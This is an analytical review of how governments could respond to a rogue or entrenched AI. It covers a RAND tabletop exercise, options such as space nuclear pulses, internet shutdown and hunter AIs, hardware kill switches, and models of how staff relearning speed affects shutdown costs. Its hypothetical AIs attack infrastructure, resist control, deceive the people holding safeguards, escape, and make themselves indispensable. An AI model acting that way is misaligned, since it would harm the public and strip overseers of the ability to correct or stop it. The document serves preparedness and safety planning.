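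### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise that RAND began running in spring 2025. Four groups of 11 to 14 people played it over two months. The players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the US president in the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

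In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents acting on their own, spreading through networks worldwide and taking control of factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

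The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. An attack by China would be an act of war, and they would want to forestall Chinese moves around Taiwan, whereas an attack by a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. A government can hardly do both, so the players wanted a quick way to trace the attack. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was behind it, such as isolating suspect data centres.

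Many of their other requests were about shutting things down. All four groups doubted that the United States could shut down so many connected machines at once, and asked which ones it could shut down separately. They wanted a list of infrastructure to unplug and, without one, used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also asked how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society. In the second turn, every group discussed backup systems for infrastructure such as finance, food and health care. Many players thought it might be "nearly impossible to respond effectively" to an AI that had already spread so far.

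These requests suggest that officials would want to know how much harm a shutdown would cause before ordering one. They do not show how the amount of harm would affect the decision, because all four groups faced nearly the same scenario. The exercise also could not test whether any measure would work, because RAND had prepared both turns in advance and nothing the players did could slow the AI down. The players did not have to manage months of shortages or pay for backup systems, which made those systems easy to request.

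Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which some players may have better-protected infrastructure. RAND could also vary relearning speed to test how much it matters. It could tell half the groups that manual operation would take one month to restore and the other half that it would take twelve, then compare how many ordered a shutdown and how soon.

Real officials might be less prepared than these players. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran two exercises of its own. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that they revealed a gap in people's understanding of what losing control of AI could lead to. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) adds that there are no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.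 A leader who received a warning might therefore have no agreed trigger for a shutdown and no estimate of the damage it would do.

### Three global responses and their costs

Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines three options the United States could carry out quickly and on its own if an AI had already spread around the world and threatened humanity.

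The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The damage to computers is hard to predict because buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal walls weakens it tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and strike back. The pulses could also cripple the electricity supply that people need to keep fighting.

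The internet could be shut down without nuclear weapons, but it has no central switch. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disconnecting the exchange points by hand would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. The US government might find it easier to stop the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its top level are headquartered in the United States. Even then, stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and it is unclear how much the loss would hinder a capable AI, though it would certainly hinder people. Vermeer expects massive economic harm if a country shuts down the internet without preparing for it, and people would then have to remove the AI without using the internet to coordinate.

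The third option is to release other AI programs against the hostile one. Some would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power it needs, while others would hunt it down and delete it. People could give a hunter whole data centres to run on, whereas the hostile AI might have to gather computing power from many places. But a hunter with enough freedom to win might escape human control. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative.

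Vermeer concludes that none of the three is reliable, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one is most important. This is a good reason not to count on last-minute global action. However, Vermeer deliberately considers an extreme opponent, which might be able to survive without people to maintain it, and leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to one data centre. He thinks such measures would probably be better than a nuclear pulse when people know where the AI is running.

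Human skill affects whether the first two options could be worth the damage they would do. Vermeer argues that a pulse makes sense only if it harms the AI more than it harms people's ability to keep responding. People who can restore basic services by hand within a month can withstand more damage than people who need a year. But if the pulse has burned out the transformers, even skilled dispatchers will have very little electricity to distribute.

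### Making an impossible recovery possible

Gruetzemacher wants people to remove the easiest routes to a decisive strategic advantage before a crisis, so that otherwise impossible recoveries become possible, though extremely costly. Robots could stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed their authorisation. Power stations could have a physical shutdown that no software can override. Governments could monitor equipment that can produce dangerous pathogens.

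These proposals rely on physical and mathematical limits, so people would not have to outthink the AI. The Ukrainian crews who closed breakers by hand had a limited form of this protection. If enough such safeguards held, people could still stop an AI they otherwise could not, though with terrible losses.

Combining capability with entrenchment gives Gruetzemacher four kinds of hostile AI:

| | Little entrenchment | Deep entrenchment |
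|---|---|---|
| **Modest capability** | A nuisance that people can contain without much trouble | A swarm of simple agents that is hard to remove because it is everywhere |
| **High capability** | A newly independent system that still relies on identifiable computers | A powerful system built into infrastructure that actively resists control |

One objection is that no preparation can constrain a sufficiently superior AI. Planners can block only the routes they think of, and an AI can deceive the people who control the physical safeguards. Gruetzemacher accepts that even good engineering would leave an AI uncertain methods such as persuasion, and says that the list of necessary safeguards would need many experts and constant revision. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* represents the view that such an incident would be unmanageable. Nobody has demonstrated a defence that would hold against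 a superintelligence, but *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the EA Forum, notes that such a defence would also protect people from a superintelligence that obeyed a rogue state or a company trying to seize power.

The objection rules out a guarantee, but safeguards can be useful without one. A physical switch only has to work against the AI that people actually face, which may be far weaker than the strongest one imaginable. Each safeguard that holds raises the capability an AI needs to win, which raises the upper end of the contested range. But people have to install safeguards before the crisis, and many would do little good unless other countries installed them too.

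### The price of a shutdown

An off switch is useless if nobody is willing to press it, even if it works perfectly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be sufficient. Gruetzemacher describes three levels of response: isolating a single data centre, disabling networks and groups of data centres, and shutting down power and industry. The rule for choosing among them is that the damage from the response should roughly match the damage from the AI. The faster people recover, the less damage the response does and the sooner leaders can justify it.

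A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that switching off the AI systems that run a country's grid cuts the electricity supply by a certain amount on the first day. Staff then make up the shortfall at a steady rate until they have fully relearned their jobs, which takes R months. If the shutdown lasts T months, the total harm, measured in months of the first day's shortfall, is

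T − T²/(2R) if the shutdown ends before the staff have finished relearning, and R/2 if it lasts longer.

| Length of the shutdown | Harm if relearning takes 12 months | Harm if relearning takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 1 month | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 6 months | 4.5 | 0.50 |
| 12 months | 6.0 | 0.50 |

In a half-month shutdown, relearning speed makes only a small difference, because the harm depends mostly on fallback capacity, which sets the size of the first day's shortfall. In a year-long shutdown, relearning in one month instead of twelve cuts the harm to a twelfth. Gruetzemacher warns that restoring the infrastructure before people have dealt with the AI would put them back where they started, so leaders cannot simply choose a short shutdown.

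The harm a shutdown would cause determines how sure leaders must be that an AI is hostile before they order one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they expect a hostile AI to do as much damage as ten months of shortfall at the first day's level, and that they order a shutdown only when the expected damage it prevents exceeds the harm it causes. To order a year-long shutdown, they would have to be 60 percent sure that the AI was hostile if relearning took twelve months, but only 5 percent sure if it took one. An official who thought human survival was at stake should act on much weaker evidence in both cases, although officials may not reason that way about a danger they have never seen.

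Recovery time can also determine whether essential supplies run out. If a country has three months' supply of food and medicine and cannot distribute more without the systems it has switched off, a twelve-month recovery could kill a large part of the population. Leaders might refuse to order such a shutdown, however sure they were that the AI was dangerous. A one-month recovery would end well before supplies ran out.

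Past cyberattacks support this reasoning only weakly. Ireland's health service, which could go back to paper, switched off all its computers, but so did Jaguar Land Rover, which had almost nothing to fall back on. A carmaker can stop work for five weeks without putting lives at risk, so its decision is weak evidence of what a government would do with a power grid.

Leaders may order a shutdown too readily if it is less disruptive. If relearning takes one month, each long false alarm would cause a total shortfall equal to half a month at the first day's level. The practice staff gained from running the grid by hand would offset some of that loss.

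### An AI that ordinary incident response can stop

Suppose a power company's dispatch AI falsifies some meter readings, and its developer can disable it within hours. Humans would stay in control whether the staff took one month or twelve to relearn their job. Faster relearning would still be worthwhile because it could spare customers many months of power cuts.

A slow recovery could make this incident more serious. A company that faces a year of manual work may keep the suspect AI running and connect it to more of its operations. The AI could then become deeply entrenched without becoming more capable. A company that could manage by hand within a month could much more easily leave the AI off until engineers knew what had gone wrong.

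Relearning lost skills in one month instead of twelve therefore makes little difference to control if the company acts correctly, but it makes the company more likely to act correctly.

### A newly independent AI on identifiable computers

Suppose a highly capable AI has broken free of its developer. Investigators know which two groups of data centres it is running in, and they think it will need four days to establish itself elsewhere. The government can switch those data centres off, but they also handle hospital records, card payments and dispatch for several power companies.

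Nobody can relearn a lost job in four days, so quick relearning can help only through its effect on the decision. Suppose leaders think the shutdown is equally likely to last half a month or a year. By the calculation above, they would expect a total loss equal to 3.2 months of the first day's shortfall if relearning took twelve months, and 0.4 months if it took one. Using the earlier estimate of the AI's damage, they would have to be about 32 percent sure before acting in the first case and 4 percent sure in the second. Suppose also that they are 5 percent sure when the warning arrives and become five percentage points surer each day. They then act at once if relearning takes one month, but wait until the sixth day, two days too late, if it takes twelve.

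In this example, the outcome depends on how quickly leaders believe staff could recover their skills, and it is decided before any recovery begins. A government that had good manual skills but had never tested them might hesitate as long as one that had none. A drill that officials watch could therefore help by showing them how quickly staff can recover, as well as by giving staff practice.

A precise enough shutdown would make relearning speed less important. If the government could switch off the AI's computers and leave the hospital and payment systems running, people would have few lost services to replace. RAND's players wanted this kind of shutdown, limited to specific systems. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), which discusses AI agents built for cyberwarfare, recommends analogue backups to limit the damage from one that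 goes rogue. Such backups would also make a shutdown less disruptive if people still knew how to use them.

None of this helps if the warning comes too late. Somani and colleagues caution that containment may fail when an AI gains control of many resources before anyone detects it. If the warning comes after the four days have passed, leaders face an AI that is already entrenched.

### An entrenched AI that still needs people

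After eight years, the dispatch AI and its copies might also run fuel deliveries, hospital schedules and much of the tax system. The AIs still need people to repair turbines, drive lorries and guard data centres. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders.

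People could not remove a far more capable AI in a few days. A shutdown might last for months, and quick relearning reduces the harm most in a shutdown of that length. It could also keep food or medicine from running out. The AI's dependence on people may give them little leverage if relearning takes twelve months, because they need the AI even more urgently. They can credibly threaten to do without it if relearning takes one month.

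They could also replace it in stages. Suppose a country has ten essential systems and only enough instructors to retrain the staff of one at a time. Retraining everyone would take ten months if each system took a month, and ten years if each took a year. On Cotra's forecast, AI would more likely than not become self-sufficient within those ten years, in which case people would lose their leverage before they had finished. A hostile AI would probably notice either programme, but it would have much less time to respond to the shorter one.

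Recovery can be no faster than relearning the slowest essential skill. If dispatchers can relearn their job in a month but water engineers need a year, a full shutdown still means a year without a reliable water supply. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that people can recover from a loss of control only if every relevant part of society has ways to absorb failures, reset and rebuild. A government that spent its whole budget on retraining dispatchers might therefore gain almost nothing.

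Skill is also not enough unless enough people prefer a hard month without the AI to the comfortable service they know. If one country switches off its copies of the AI, countries that keep theirs running could undo its work.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a related argument about rival countries in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster rather than winning the race to advanced AI, partly by making its AI industry more resilient. This could deter conflict and give leaders more options. An entrenched AI would be harder to deter than a foreign government if nobody knew what it wanted, but keeping options open would still be valuable.

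### A self-sufficient AI with decisive superiority

An AI that runs its own power stations, factories and repair robots loses nothing when people stop working for it, and switching off the public grid would mostly hurt people. If the AI is also far better than people at fighting, relearning lost skills in one month instead of twelve does not change who holds power, so the either-or argument is correct in this case.

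Quick relearning might still affect how many people survive. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence. An AI that had taken control and was indifferent to people might stop running the systems that feed them. People who could learn to grow and distribute food by hand within a month would have a much better chance of surviving than those who needed a year. Learning quickly would not protect them from an AI that was trying to kill them.

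Any larger benefit from relearning skills quickly has to come before the AI can operate without people. If quick relearning made a shutdown bearable enough that people stopped the AI while it still depended on them, it would never become self-sufficient.

### When nobody attacks

People could also lose control without facing an opponent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think that loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen even if no AI tried to seize power.

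The argument starts from the fact that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies pay workers, who spend their wages on what companies produce. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, companies and countries that keep people in charge will fall behind those that don't. Countries that live on oil money are a partial precedent, since a government that doesn't depend on taxes has less reason to listen to its citizens.

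Attempts to fix one part of the problem can make another part worse. If the state taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people come to depend on the state instead of on jobs, and the state gains power over them just as it stops depending on their work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the eventual loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible.

Skills may start to disappear before AI can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues call it *anticipatory disinvestment* when companies and individuals stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. A student who believes that AI will run the grid in five years has little reason to train as a dispatcher. The power company might then have to automate dispatch because it can't find staff, even if the AI is not yet very good.

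Suppose a country later decides that it has handed over too much to AI. No AI resists, but the country has to replace AI throughout its economy while competing with countries that keep theirs. If relearning takes a month, the country suffers a short recession, but if it takes a year or more, companies may go bankrupt and voters may reverse the policy long before people are good at their jobs again. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that society could dismantle what it needs to function without AI so thoroughly that reversal becomes practically impossible, even if the risks become obvious.

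In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) models people who work either with AI or without it and tend to copy colleagues who do better. When everyone relies on AI, a return to unaided work has to begin with a few people who give up AI. They have almost no skill at first, so their work is poor and they may go back to AI before they improve. The return spreads only if their skill, averaged over the time they hold out, is greater than the value of work done with AI, on a scale where an expert's unaided work is worth 1.

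At the model's standard rate of relearning, this happens only if AI-assisted work is worth less than 0.32. If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises to 0.49. How fast they lost their skills does not affect the threshold, though it does affect how easily a population becomes dependent. Relearning speed therefore matters more than deskilling speed in the model's account of whether people can return.

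Both thresholds are low, however, so people in the model never go back by choice when AI does better work than an expert, the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues. A government would have to make AI less attractive. If AI-assisted work is worth 1.2, a tax on it would have to take more than 0.88 before people went back at the standard rate of relearning, and more than 0.71 if they relearned twice as fast. Doubling the speed reduces the necessary tax by about a fifth, but the tax would still equal most of an expert's output. The government could also pay people while they relearn, which the model leaves out.

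A temporary increase in the value of AI-assisted work can leave people dependent on AI after the increase ends. In one of Lambiotte's simulations, this value starts at 0.6 and few people rely on AI. The value then doubles for a while, perhaps because prices are low, before returning to 0.6. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, an increase that lasts roughly 16 weeks has this effect.

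It also matters who has the remaining skill. In the model's main example, skill held by people who work without AI does about three times as much to bring a return as the same amount held by AI users, who keep losing it. This suggests that a company should keep a small team that always works by hand instead of relying on what its AI users still remember. These results come from equations and simulations, not measurements of real workers.

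*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. Wars, recessions and accidents could interrupt it and make people work without AI for a time. Whether they kept working that way would depend partly on how fast they relearned. Suppose an accident takes AI services offline for three months. People who relearn in one month work competently for the other two, and some may decide they can manage with less AI. People who need twelve months are still struggling when the service returns, and most will be glad to have it back.
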